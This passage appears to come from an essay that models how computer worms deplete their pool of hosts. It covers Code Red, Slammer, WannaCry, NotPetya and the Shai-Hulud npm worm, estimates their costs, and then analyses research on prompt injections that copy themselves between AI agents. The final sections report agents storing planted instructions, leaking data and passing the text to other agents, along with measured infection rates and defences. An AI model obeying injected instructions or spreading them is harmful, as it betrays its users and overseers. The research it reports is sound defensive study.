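Each new infection takes one host out of the susceptible pool. While the worm is finding that host, defenders patch another m/(bi). They save the most hosts per infection at the start, when i is small and new infections are rare. If a share i0 is infected at the beginning and everyone else is susceptible, adding up these changes gives:

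s = 1 − i − (m/b) ln(i/i0)

The race ends when every host is either infected or patched, so that s is 0. The final infected share therefore satisfies:

i + (m/b) ln(i/i0) = 1

The second term is the share that defenders patch in time. For Code Red, with one infected host among 360,000, b is 1.8 per hour and m is 0.01 per hour, so m/b is 0.0056. If i is 0.93, the logarithm is 12.7 and the second term is 0.07, so the two terms add up to 1.

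The table gives the final infected share for three values of the patching rate, m. When m is 0.01 per hour, defenders patch about 1 per cent of the remaining susceptible hosts every hour, and when it is 0.1, they patch about 10 per cent. When m is 1, they would patch 63 per cent in the first hour if there were no worm. Code Red and Slammer start from one infected host, and Witty starts from 160.

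| Worm | Pool | b (per hour) | m = 0.01 | m = 0.1 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 360,000 | 1.8 | 93% | 35% | 0.002% |
| Witty | 12,000 | 9.8 | 99.6% | 96% | 61% |
| Slammer | 75,000 | 420 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97% |

Patching at 10 per cent an hour instead of 1 per cent would have spared about 210,000 more machines from Code Red, but only about 180 more from Slammer. Patching can make a real difference against Code Red because the worm needs about seven hours to infect half the vulnerable machines. Slammer, at its initial rate, needs just over a minute and a half.

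However fast a worm spreads, it cannot infect more hosts than are susceptible. Its speed affects how many of them it infects before they are patched. Only the ratio of the patching rate, m, to the spreading rate, b, matters, so making a worm ten times faster has the same effect as patching ten times more slowly. If Code Red had been ten times faster, with 10 per cent of hosts patched an hour, it would have infected 93 per cent of susceptible hosts instead of 35 per cent. Making Slammer ten times faster would have added less than 0.3 percentage points, because it was already infecting nearly all of them.

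When patching is fast enough to keep i small, the formula simplifies to a final count of about exp(b/m) times the starting number of infected hosts. For Code Red with an m of 1, that is about 6 machines. Halving the patching rate raises the total to about 37, and halving the rate again raises it to about 1,300. In *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005) found the same pattern in a more detailed model, where final infections grow roughly exponentially with the ratio of the infection rate to the patching rate.

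The formula generously assumes that defenders start work at the first infection and never slow down. But it also underestimates the time they had against Slammer, because it keeps b at 420 even though congestion soon slowed the real worm. If Slammer took the full ten minutes, patching at 10 per cent an hour would have protected up to 1.7 per cent of the pool instead of 0.3 per cent.

Real patching has seldom been as fast as 10 per cent an hour. On the Monday after Slammer, Microsoft said that users were downloading its patch 6,800 times an hour. That would be 9 per cent an hour if every download had gone to one of the 75,000 vulnerable machines, but it is only 0.7 per cent of all the copies Microsoft had sold. After Code Red, most hosts took 16 days to remove the flaw. If half had done so by then at a steady rate, the patching rate m was about 0.002 per hour, and at that rate the worm in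 the model infects almost 99 per cent of its pool.

Even a slow patch can limit a worm's damage. Against Code Red, patching just 1 per cent an hour would save some 25,000 machines. Shakkottai and Srikant therefore overstate their case in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* when they call a patching scheme "practically useless" against Code Red unless it reaches most hosts within about seven hours. But they do show why a fixed number of servers is a poor way to distribute a patch. The servers supply the same number of copies every hour, while the worm grows exponentially. If computers passed the patch on to one another, it would spread exponentially too. Shakkottai and Srikant calculate that if patches spread twice as fast as the worm, infections would peak at around 1,000 hosts and end in about five hours.

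### How quickly defenders must react

Patching every machine is slow, so network operators may try to block the worm's traffic first. In the 2003 paper *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated how soon operators would have to do this. The simulated worms choose addresses at random, and 360,000 hosts are vulnerable. Operators can block all traffic from machines they know to be infected, or filter out packets that match the worm's code, whichever machine sends them. In the first set of simulations, every network takes part in the blocking.

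Blocking infected machines worked against a worm like Code Red, which made 10 scans a second, only if each machine was blocked less than 20 minutes after it was infected. At that scan rate an infected host takes about 20 minutes to infect another, so a quicker block keeps R0 below 1. Filtering by content allowed about two hours, because one description of the worm is enough to stop every copy. A defence counted as successful only if no more than 1 per cent of hosts were infected after 24 hours in 95 out of 100 outbreaks.

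Faster worms left operators far less time to respond. To keep infections to 10 per cent when a worm made 100 scans a second, they had to block each infected machine within 3 minutes or start filtering by content within 18 minutes. At 1,000 scans a second, filtering had to start within 2 minutes. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could react in time.

Slammer was faster still. Each infected machine infected about seven others a minute, so operators would have had to block each one within about 9 seconds to contain the worm. Filtering everywhere at once would have had to start within about 57 seconds of the first infection to keep the total below 750 hosts, or 1 per cent of the pool. Weaver and colleagues likewise estimated that defenders had between 30 seconds and a minute to act.

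Even a defence that reacts quickly can fail if it has gaps. In a more realistic simulation, the 100 best-connected networks filtered the worm's traffic, covering 99.7 per cent of the routes between networks. A worm making 100 scans a second still infected at least 18 per cent of the vulnerable hosts within a day, even when the filters reacted in less than a second. At 30 scans a second, the same defence could hold it to 1 per cent. A faster worm finds more hosts through the same gaps in a day, before people have time to clean and patch them.

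## 2017 to 2025: WannaCry, NotPetya and what decides the cost of a worm

Slammer and Witty each infected most of a small pool of machines. In 2017 the worms WannaCry and NotPetya infected hundreds of thousands of machines and made their files unreadable. No earlier worm has a usable estimate of its cost, so these two are the best test of whether harm is proportional to the number of hosts infected.

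Both worms used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. It gave an attacker control of a computer over the network, without any action by the user. The US National Security Agency had developed the exploit and kept it secret for at least five years. A group called the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a patch.

### WannaCry and its kill switch

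WannaCry began to spread on 12 May 2017. It encrypted the files on each machine and demanded a ransom, but first it tried to contact a random-looking web address and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic, found the address in the code and registered it about seven hours into the outbreak. After that, most newly infected machines got an answer, so the worm didn't encrypt their files or spread from them.

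Halstead and Righetti put the number of machines infected by then at about 230,000. That was less than 0.1 per cent of the roughly 400 million computers running Windows 8 or an older version, all of which might have been vulnerable if nobody had installed the patch. The real pool of hosts was smaller, because many owners had patched their machines and some old systems crashed instead of running the worm. *WannaCry ransomware attack* cites a study by the security company Kaspersky in which 98 per cent of the victims ran Windows 7. Even if only 10 million machines were vulnerable, WannaCry had infected little more than 2 per cent of them, so it did not stop for lack of hosts.

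The number of infections is uncertain. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), published two weeks after the attack, estimated that the worm had disrupted a few hundred thousand systems before the kill switch worked. *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic* (Neino, 2017), given to the US Congress in June, put the number at between 1 and 2 million. Both estimates rely on contacts with the kill-switch server, which did not exist during the first seven hours of the attack.

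Kryptos Logic also estimated that the kill switch averted 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections in two weeks. This estimate can count the same computer more than once, because the worm could attack an unpatched machine repeatedly. Neino describes one hospital where the company recorded about 275,000 thwarted attempts in two days.

The kill switch suppressed the outbreak but did not make any machine immune. Attackers tried to knock the kill switch's server offline with floods of traffic, and Kryptos Logic warned that WannaCry could start spreading again if they succeeded. *Ransomware*, a study of attacks on Windows networks, reports that a search of the internet two years later found more than a million computers with the old file-sharing protocol still switched on. Some of these may have had the patch, and the search could not detect machines behind firewalls.

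### NotPetya's two ways in

NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) attributes it to Russian military intelligence, which aimed it at Ukraine. The attackers had planted a back door in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian firms used for their tax returns. Multinational companies also used the program in their Ukrainian offices, and the worm spread from there to their networks abroad.

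Inside a network, NotPetya used EternalBlue to enter unpatched machines. It also carried a tool called Mimikatz, which reads administrators' passwords from a computer's memory, and it could use those passwords to enter patched machines. One unpatched computer could therefore give the worm access to many patched ones, so the number of machines it could infect grew as it spread.

Unlike WannaCry, NotPetya did not use EternalBlue to jump from one organisation's network to another, so it could saturate one network and miss the next, much as measles infected some Faroese villages and missed others. Halstead and Righetti collect reports that it infected 90 per cent of the computers at a Ukrainian bank, 70 per cent at the post office and nearly all the Windows machines in a group of hospitals.

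NotPetya caused an estimated total of about 664,000 infections worldwide. This figure is based on an anonymous expert's estimate of 500,000 infections in Ukraine and assumes that Ukraine had three-quarters of the total. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the attackers could not restore the files.

### What the two worms cost

Crosignani and colleagues found eight large companies outside Ukraine and Russia that had reported NotPetya losses totalling $1.8 billion. The drug maker Merck lost $670 million, the delivery company FedEx $400 million and the shipping company Maersk $300 million. They compared the eight companies' customers with similar firms that did not depend on those companies, and estimated that the customers had lost $7.3 billion in profits. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. The eight companies' suppliers showed no significant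 loss.

About 80 per cent of the measured cost therefore fell on firms that bought from the victims. The $9.1 billion total may be too high because some sales were only delayed and others went to competitors, or too low because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies. Halstead and Righetti settle on roughly $10 billion. A cruder method, starting from a Ukrainian minister's claim that the attack cost 0.5 per cent of the country's GDP, gives them only $2.6 billion.

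The published cost is $17,000 per infection, although $10 billion divided by 664,000 infections is about $15,000. The higher figure probably comes from the unrounded total of $11.3 billion, which is $9.1 billion converted to 2023 dollars. A larger problem with both figures is that they leave out the losses of Ukrainian firms but count the infections in Ukraine, which had three-quarters of the infected machines. Dividing the $11.3 billion among the roughly 164,000 infections elsewhere gives about $69,000 each. The minister's claim implies about $1,100 for each infection in Ukraine.

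That is about a 60-fold difference for the same worm. Some of it reflects income per person, which was 17 times as high in Germany as in Ukraine, and some reflects differences in how the costs were estimated. The rest depends on what the infected machines were used for and how many other businesses relied on them. Maersk reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, so its own loss was about $6,000 per machine.

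Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost $1 billion to $4 billion. They calculated the upper figure by multiplying 230,000 infections by $17,000, NotPetya's cost per infection. This method assumes that cost is proportional to infections, so the figure cannot be used to test that assumption. If WannaCry had infected 2 million machines, as Neino thought possible, the same method would give $34 billion.

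England's National Health Service (NHS) was one of WannaCry's best-known victims. Ghafur and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, put the value of lost hospital activity at £5.9 million. The health department's estimate was about £92 million, including £73 million for recovering data and systems. Estimates that vary this much for one health service are a weak basis for a global total.

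WannaCry disrupted some hospitals without infecting them. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS trusts were warned about WannaCry cyber attack, NAO report finds* reports that the worm affected at least 81 of 236 hospital trusts, including some that had switched off their systems as a precaution. Digital Health, covering the same National Audit Office investigation, reports that the worm infected 37 trusts and locked them out of devices. The other 44 had disruption without that kind of infection.

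### If WannaCry had kept spreading

Halstead and Righetti also calculate how much damage WannaCry could have done without a kill switch or a patch. They start from the 230,000 infections at seven hours and double the number every 1.2 hours until it passes the pool of 400 million. At a constant cost per infection, the damage after 13 more hours would be $3.9 trillion. They consider this far too high, partly because a real worm's spread would follow an S-shaped curve.

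The logistic equation used for Code Red shows how much difference the curve makes. A doubling time of 1.2 hours gives a K of 0.58 per hour. At the start of the calculation the ratio of infected to uninfected machines is 230,000 to 399.77 million, or 0.000575. After t more hours:

a/(1 − a) = 0.000575 × exp(0.58t)

Here a is the infected share of the pool. The table uses the unrounded value of K.

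| Extra hours | Constant doubling | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 million | 2.3 million |
| 8 | 23 million | 22 million |
| 10 | 74 million | 63 million |
| 12 | 236 million | 148 million |
| 13 | 420 million | 205 million |
| 16 | – | 342 million |
| 24 | – | 399 million |

Running out of uninfected machines delays most of the damage by several hours but does not prevent it. The two curves are almost the same for the first eight hours. On the logistic curve, the worm has infected only half the pool after 13 hours, which cuts the damage at that point from $3.9 trillion to $1.8 trillion. After 24 hours it has infected nearly all 400 million machines, and the damage is about $3.5 trillion.

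WannaCry also had a built-in limit. It stopped scanning after 24 hours until somebody restarted the machine, but this would have protected almost no machines. At the same growth rate, one infected machine would infect about 14 others in 24 hours while hosts were plentiful, and an R0 of 14 leaves about one host in a million uninfected.

The doubling time of 1.2 hours is somewhat doubtful. If infections had doubled at that rate from the beginning, WannaCry would have needed about 4,000 infected machines at the start to reach 230,000 in seven hours. Starting from one machine, infections would have had to double about every 24 minutes. The worm may have spread faster at first and then slowed. If infections had kept doubling every 24 minutes, it would have infected half the pool a little over four hours after the seventh hour, instead of about 13 hours after it.

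It is also uncertain how well the logistic curve describes WannaCry. Chernikova and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models*, found that a more elaborate model fitted recorded WannaCry attacks much better than the SI, SIS and SIR models. In one laboratory test the worm did not spread exponentially, but the network had only 50 computers, as Halstead and Righetti point out, and a worm soon runs short of hosts in a network that small.

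### How much time defenders would gain

Halstead and Righetti expect a worm to slow down once it has infected a third to a half of the pool, which would give defenders longer to disconnect or patch the rest. In the logistic calculation, the worm takes nearly four hours to go from half the pool to 90 per cent, compared with one hour under constant doubling.

The gain comes late, however. New infections peak at the halfway point, here at about 58 million an hour, so if defenders wait for the slowdown, half the pool will already be infected.

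Patching would have to be unusually fast to change the outcome. Halstead and Righetti cite Microsoft's figures for a flaw in its Exchange email software that attackers were exploiting in 2021. Owners patched 80 per cent of the servers within ten days, which they think was faster than average. In the race between infection and patching described for Slammer, that pace would save only about 9 per cent of the 400 million machines, even if patching began at the seventh hour. If owners protected 10 per cent of the remaining machines every hour, they would save about 90 per cent. Without a patch, they could do this only by disconnecting machines or blocking the worm's traffic.

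### Why more infections may add less harm

Halstead and Righetti doubt that costs grow in proportion to infections, because a firm may close once a worm has infected a tenth of its computers and because technicians can reuse their cleaning methods. The number of closures depends on how the infections are distributed among firms. Suppose that 1,000 firms have 1,000 computers each, and that any firm closes when a tenth of its computers are infected. A worm that infects 100,000 computers closes all 1,000 firms if it infects 100 computers in each, but only 100 firms if it infects every computer in those firms and none elsewhere. NotPetya's outbreaks were closer to the second pattern, which limited the number of firms it closed but left those firms with little working equipment.

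This also makes the late slowdown less valuable. If WannaCry had spread evenly among firms, it would have reached a tenth of the 400 million machines about nine hours into the extra time. Every firm would then have closed before depletion slowed the worm much.

Sometimes the last few infections do the most damage. NotPetya came close to wiping all of Maersk's data, but one backup domain controller, a server that manages access to a company's network, survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline before the worm arrived. Losing that machine could have done far more harm than losing another thousand office PCs. The cost of a worm can therefore level off once a firm has stopped operating, then rise steeply again when the worm reaches the last backup.

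Ghafur and colleagues calculated that hospital activity worth £35 million would have been lost if the worm had infected every NHS trust in England. That is about six times the loss they estimated from the actual attack, which infected about a sixth as many trusts. Harm may therefore be roughly proportional to the number of organisations that have to stop work, even when it isn't proportional to the number of computers infected. Their calculation covers one day's attack and leaves out the cost of repairing systems.

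Halstead and Righetti compare their own extrapolations with three scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's. In each, a worm arrives by email, spreads inside companies and encrypts their computers, about 30 million to 73 million in all. The total cost ranges from $85 billion to $193 billion, or about $2,600 to $2,800 per computer. In the mildest scenario, lost production and consumption account for $50 billion, losses at other firms for $26 billion and cleanup for only $8 billion.

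The cost per computer barely changes as the scenarios get worse, but this is a result of how the Lloyd's model works, not evidence about real costs. Lloyd's also assumed that a worm could infect only 10 to 20 per cent of the computers in most kinds of company, a far smaller share than NotPetya infected at several companies. But a worm that needs someone to open an email should spread less easily than one that uses EternalBlue.

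From these estimates, Halstead and Righetti conclude that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms could have cost around $100 billion. They use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion for the cost of a major worm today. Security has improved since 2017, and newer systems can detect a computer that suddenly starts scanning its network, even when the worm uses an unknown flaw. But AI may help attackers write exploits.

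### Six outbreaks compared

The table includes ILOVEYOU, which spread by email in 2000. It is usually called a worm, though it needed people to open an attachment. Without a measured doubling time for it, the table gives the longest average doubling time that would let it spread from one machine to 50 million in ten days.

| Outbreak | Pool | Infections | Doubling time | Payload | Estimated cost |
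|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | Unknown | About 50 million | 9 hours or less | Corrupted documents | Over $0.8 billion claimed; unreliable |
| Code Red, 2001 | 360,000 to 2 million | About 360,000 | 23 to 26 minutes | Flooded a website | Over $0.8 billion claimed; unreliable |
| Slammer, 2003 | About 80,000 to 125,000 | At least 75,000 | About 6 seconds | None | Over $0.8 billion claimed; unreliable |
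| Witty, 2004 | About 12,000 | Up to 12,000 | About 4 minutes | Overwrote parts of disks | No estimate |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Unknown, at most 400 million | 230,000, perhaps up to 2 million | About 1.2 hours | Encrypted files | $1 billion to $4 billion; uncertain |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Unknown | About 664,000 | Unknown | Made whole disks unreadable | About $10 billion; uncertain |

The three claims all exceed $0.8 billion because Halstead and Righetti use a dataset that lists only attacks for which some public source claims at least that much damage. They regard most of those sources as unreliable. Many of the largest early estimates came from Mi2g, a security firm that kept its method secret and could attract customers with alarming figures. Its data imply that damage from major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of US organisations found a 1.6-fold rise in the cost of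 cybercrime. Figures given to a congressional hearing for the email worm SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the cost estimates from before 2005 were ten or more times too high.

The table has only two usable costs, one partly derived from the other, so it can't provide a formula for damage. It does show that the size of the pool of vulnerable machines is a poor guide to the number of infections. If the usual count is right, WannaCry infected fewer machines than Code Red, even though WannaCry's pool had the largest known upper limit. Slammer and Witty came much closer to infecting their whole pools.

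Speed shows no clear relation to cost either. Slammer doubled about 700 times as fast as WannaCry but ran out of hosts after infecting far fewer machines, and most of its harm came from the network traffic it generated. Speed still mattered for WannaCry, because Hutchins needed time to find the kill switch. At a doubling time of 1.2 hours, each further hour of delay would have raised infections by 78 per cent.

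A worm's payload can affect its cost more than a large difference in the number of machines infected. Conficker, a 2008 worm, infected about 10 million machines, roughly 15 times as many as NotPetya. Its makers, a group of Ukrainian criminals, never used the botnet for a significant attack because they feared prosecution. Conficker's victims had to clean their machines but kept their data. NotPetya also destroyed more on each machine than WannaCry, which mainly encrypted data files and in some cases left a way to recover them. Nobody can say how much of the difference in cost this explains, because the two worms hit different companies.

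### Shai-Hulud and the reach of a single account

The number of hosts is hard to define for Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025. It spread through npm, the largest registry of JavaScript packages, which are pieces of code that developers publish for others to build into their own programs. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that the worm compromised more than 500 packages.

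Its hosts were developers' accounts. On a developer's computer, the worm searched for passwords and access tokens, which let programs log in to online services. It then logged in to the registry as that developer and put its code into packages, according to *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), a notice from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). When another developer installed an infected package, the worm could steal that person's credentials and repeat the process.

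An account's reach depends on who installs its packages. If 1,000 other package publishers install one infected package, the worm has up to 1,000 new hosts. If nobody installs it, the worm spreads no further from that account. A person who installs the package but publishes nothing can lose credentials without passing the worm on, so there can be many more victims than accounts that spread the worm. Likewise, 500 infected packages may belong to far fewer than 500 developers.

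The worm is likely to reach the best-connected accounts early, just as a human epidemic tends to reach the people with the most contacts early. Protecting those accounts would reduce its spread much more than protecting the same number at random. The registry can also remove an infected package for everyone at once, a defence no one had against WannaCry. However, removal does not delete copies that people have already installed, and the attacker still has any stolen credentials.

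A second wave in November 2025 compromised almost 500 packages, according to NCSC's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025). WASOC's *NPM Supply Chain Compromise Activity* (2025), from the government of Western Australia, describes infected versions of legitimate packages that stole credentials during installation, so a developer did not have to run the program to be affected.

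Even after an infected computer is cleaned, the attacker can use a token stolen from it to publish another infected package, as long as the token still works. Xcitium's *Shai-Hulud NPM Malware Attack Exposes 400,000 Secrets and Underscores Supply Chain Risks* (2025), which relays research by the security company Wiz, reports that the second wave exposed about 400,000 credentials in some 30,000 online code repositories. That total includes some noise and is not a count of victims. More than 60 per cent of the stolen npm tokens were still valid in early December, over a week after the wave began, so the attacker could still use most of those accounts.

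## 2024 to 2026: malicious instructions that spread between AI agents

Shai-Hulud needed stolen credentials to move from one developer to the next, but malicious text can spread between AI agents without them because agents read text and act on it. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something an agent will read, such as an email or a shared file, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) calls this "a frontier security challenge".

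If malicious instructions lead an agent to repeat them in what it writes, other agents may read them and do the same. The replicator is then a piece of text, and its hosts are agents. An agent is susceptible if it can read the text, tends to follow it and can pass it on. Susceptibility is less clear-cut here than with a worm that exploits a flaw in Windows, because the same agent may ignore the text once and follow it the next time.

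Researchers first demonstrated malicious instructions spreading between AI agents in 2024. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes Morris II, which spread between AI email assistants that consulted old messages when writing new ones. Each affected assistant leaked confidential data. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes two other early demonstrations. In Prompt Infection, text copied itself between agents that exchanged messages. In Agent Smith, an altered image in one simulated agent's memory spread to others as the agents interacted in pairs.

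Testing whether such a replicator runs out of hosts requires a limited population. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) followed ideas through several generations of paired agents. They simulated a fixed number of meetings in each generation because the number of infected agents would otherwise have grown exponentially. This design can measure how readily an idea spreads, but not how a shrinking supply of new hosts slows that spread.

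### Thirty assistants that share files

The simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) have a limited population. Each simulated person has an AI assistant with private memory and files. The assistants cannot message each other. They read, write and edit files only when their users ask, and the users exchange some of those files. An assistant that reads an infected file may store the file's malicious instructions in its memory and later write them into a file on another subject, which someone else's assistant then reads.

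The largest simulations had 30 assistants, about 190 tasks and up to 60 time steps. Each started with three infected files, held by three different assistants. The researchers ran three populations of this size on each of four AI models, and all the assistants in a run used the same model. The table gives R separately for assistants infected early and those infected later.

| Model | Assistants infected | R, infected by step 15 | R, infected in steps 16–30 |
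|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90–100% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% | 1.6 | 0.7 |

The R values are rough because each early value is based on only 19 to 30 assistants. One Kimi assistant infected 19 others, and without it the early R for Kimi would be about 1.4.

These results also depended on a server run by the attacker, which kept the text from degrading as assistants copied it. In tests without the server, which used a different model and groups of at most 12 assistants, one infected file led an average of 21 per cent of assistants to store both the attacker's goal and the instructions for spreading it.

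### Did the text run out of hosts?

R fell below 1 in all four cases, which is consistent with hosts running short but does not prove it on its own. Each infection has only one source, so over a whole outbreak the average host infects at most one other. If the early hosts infect more than one each, the later ones must infect fewer than one on average, whatever ends the outbreak. The Ebola epidemic would show the same pattern.

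Assistants infected late also had less time to infect others, so the researchers did not calculate R beyond step 30. This bias should be modest for steps 16 to 30, because the runs lasted at least 51 steps and the median time from an assistant's infection to the infections it caused was 10 steps.

The number of assistants left uninfected is better evidence. With GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at most three of the 30 assistants escaped infection in any run. Nobody cleaned the assistants or blocked the files, so the only plausible reason the spread ended is that it ran out of hosts. The researchers knew the exact size of the population, which is unknown in most real epidemics. They had also arranged the tasks so that at least two separate chains of files could reach each assistant, which made nearly the whole population available to infect.

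Depletion explains less of the result for GPT-5.6 Luna, where 20 to 40 per cent of assistants escaped infection. Across all the runs, 17 assistants read an infected file without becoming infected, and 15 of them used Luna. One read six infected versions and never adopted the attacker's goal.

The early R, which averaged 1.66, is probably well below R0. By step 15, the text had infected 103 of the 360 assistants in the 12 runs, so the number left to infect was falling while the researchers measured R. If R0 were 1.66, the SIR model with three of 30 hosts infected at the start would give a final size of about 73 per cent, but the text infected 88 per cent. The SIR model also assumes that hosts recover, whereas infected assistants in the smaller simulations almost never lost the instructions from memory.

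Of the infected assistants, 53 per cent infected no others, while the fifth that infected the most caused 69 per cent of the transmissions. Unlike the sociable and less sociable hosts in the earlier example, the assistants differed mainly in how much they spread the text. Among assistants that had at least five turns, the text infected 93 per cent of those whose files had many readers and 92 per cent of those whose files had few. The unequal spreading therefore probably did little to limit the outbreaks, and starting with three infected files reduced the risk of an outbreak dying out early. Every run produced an outbreak, although four of the 36 assistants that held a starting file never became infected.

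### Old files can infect again

A file can keep infecting assistants long after it is written. In one DeepSeek run, a file written at step 5 directly infected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps. Those assistants and the ones they infected made up 22 of the run's 30 infections. In another run, the first assistant to read an infected file resisted it, but three others later read it, and they and their successors accounted for 25 of the 28 infections.

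Clearing an assistant's memory does not end the danger, because the next infected file can put the text back. The researchers did not simulate such cleaning, but if cleaned agents can be reinfected, the SIS model fits better than the SIR model.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, apply an SIS model to OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI agents. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. They ran 2,250 trials on an isolated test system and counted a trial as a success if the malicious instructions entered an agent's settings, took effect after a restart and then appeared in the agent's messages. Overall, 63 per cent of trials succeeded, ranging from 40 per cent with the most resistant of five language models to 84 per cent with the least resistant. In 90 further trials, no agent removed the instructions by itself over five restarts.

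The outbreak among 40,000 agents is a calculation based on these trials. Suppose that each infected agent contacts five others per cycle and succeeds with 84 per cent of them, which gives 4.2 new infections while nearly all agents are susceptible. Owners clean 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle. If i is the infected share, the SIS equation is:

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi

Zhang and colleagues convert the figures per cycle into continuous rates:

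β = ln(1 + 5 × 0.84) = 1.65

γ = −ln(1 − 0.05) = 0.051

The infected share stops changing when new infections balance cleaning, so that β(1 − i) = γ. This gives:

i = 1 − γ/β = 1 − 0.051/1.65 = 0.97

About 38,800 of the 40,000 agents would be infected at any time. In each cycle, owners would clean nearly 2,000 agents and the text would infect the same number. New infections would add up to 40,000 about every 20 cycles.

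### How much cleaning would end it

The outbreak ends only if γ is at least as large as β. In one cycle, one infected agent infects 4.2 others, making 5.2 in total. Owners would have to clean 4.2 of every 5.2 infected agents, or about 81 per cent, including those infected in that same cycle. With the most resistant model, the figure is 67 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues' own formula gives a cleaning rate that would prevent large-scale infection, though few owners are likely to achieve it. Their conclusion that frequent cleaning alone cannot prevent it is therefore too strong. They also show that the outbreak dies out if each agent contacts only one other per cycle and owners clean half the infected agents. At the average success rate of 63 per cent, cleaning 39 per cent would be enough.

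The outcome changes if cleaning also makes an agent immune, perhaps because its owner closes the route the text came in by. The table compares the same outbreak with and without immunity, assuming five contacts and an 84 per cent success rate.

| Cleaned per cycle | Infected at any time, if cleaned agents can catch it again | Ever infected, if cleaned agents are immune |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | Nearly 100% |
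| 50% | 58% | 88% |
| 70% | 27% | 49% |
| 81% | 0% | 0% |

With immunity, the outbreak always ends, but it can still be very large. If owners clean 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle, the text infects almost every agent once. The number infected then halves about every 14 cycles, and the last infections disappear after roughly 200 cycles. If owners clean half of infected agents per cycle, about 5,000 agents are never infected.

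The projection assumes that agents mix evenly and that all of them run the same model with default settings. If only one contact in ten reached a susceptible agent, cleaning 30 per cent per cycle would end the outbreak. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread outside the laboratory, where people might notice odd requests and agents would have other messages to handle. They don't say how long a cycle lasts, so it is unclear from the model whether defenders would have hours or months.

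### What sets the size of the pool

The number of agents susceptible to a particular text depends partly on how many use a model that follows it. The 40,000 active copies of OpenClaw may therefore not all be susceptible, just as the 6 million servers running Microsoft's software were not all open to Code Red. *Share-Borne AI Virus* adapted the text separately to each model. This took 109 test runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna, and the researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. They did not test mixed populations, where a text adapted to one model might often fail on the others.

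Differences in the software around the model seem to offer less protection. Zhang and colleagues adapted their text to Hermes Agent, a separately developed program, and succeeded in 57 per cent of trials, compared with 91 per cent for a similar route in OpenClaw. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), Zha and Wang report that text spread over three hops between different agent programs without being adapted to each one. The pool of possible hosts can therefore be larger than the user base of any single product.

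Agents that share a model can also fail together without infecting each other. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated a stock market in which AI agents read the same news. A single fake headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents, because they all sold at once. Running out of hosts could not slow the crash, since the harm did not have to pass from one agent to the next. Wang and Saxena also calculate that if ten agents read the same channel, one compromised agent could start an outbreak even against the most resistant leading model. With ten readers, R0 is above 1 whenever more than 10 per cent of attacks succeed.

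The spread also depends on what agents are allowed to read and write. When Zhang and colleagues stopped OpenClaw agents from running unapproved commands, the agents no longer carried out the harmful instructions but still passed the text on. A sandbox, a sealed-off workspace whose changes disappear when a session ends, stopped the spread completely. None of the 82 usable settings files the researchers found on GitHub had a sandbox switched on, though owners who publish their settings may not be typical.

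Written warnings in an agent's settings helped less. The strictest warning lowered the success rate from 65 to 37 per cent across four models. With five contacts and 5 per cent cleaning per cycle, that drop would reduce the infected share in the SIS model only from 96 to 95 per cent, because R0 would still be far above 1.

Screening what an agent stores may work better. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a filter that checks whether stored instructions seem to come from someone other than the user. The filter caught all 104 infected memories from the main attack but wrongly flagged 4 of 24 legitimate instructions.

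A vendor may be able to protect many agents at once. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that searches for weaknesses so that the company can fix them before wider release. A vendor that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for all its customers, including those whose agents are not yet infected. It can't replace copies of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so the owners of those copies have to do it themselves.

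The timing of a fix would still matter. In the projection with 84 per cent success, which ignores cleaning, a complete fix that reached every agent after five cycles would hold the total to about 3,500 infected agents. If the fix came after eight cycles, the text would already have infected about 37,000.

### Agents in real use

All the infection rates and values of R above come from tests, simulations or calculations. There is much less evidence from agents in real use. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts containing prompt injections within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The count measures how often attackers tried to reach agents, but not how many agents obeyed or copied the text.

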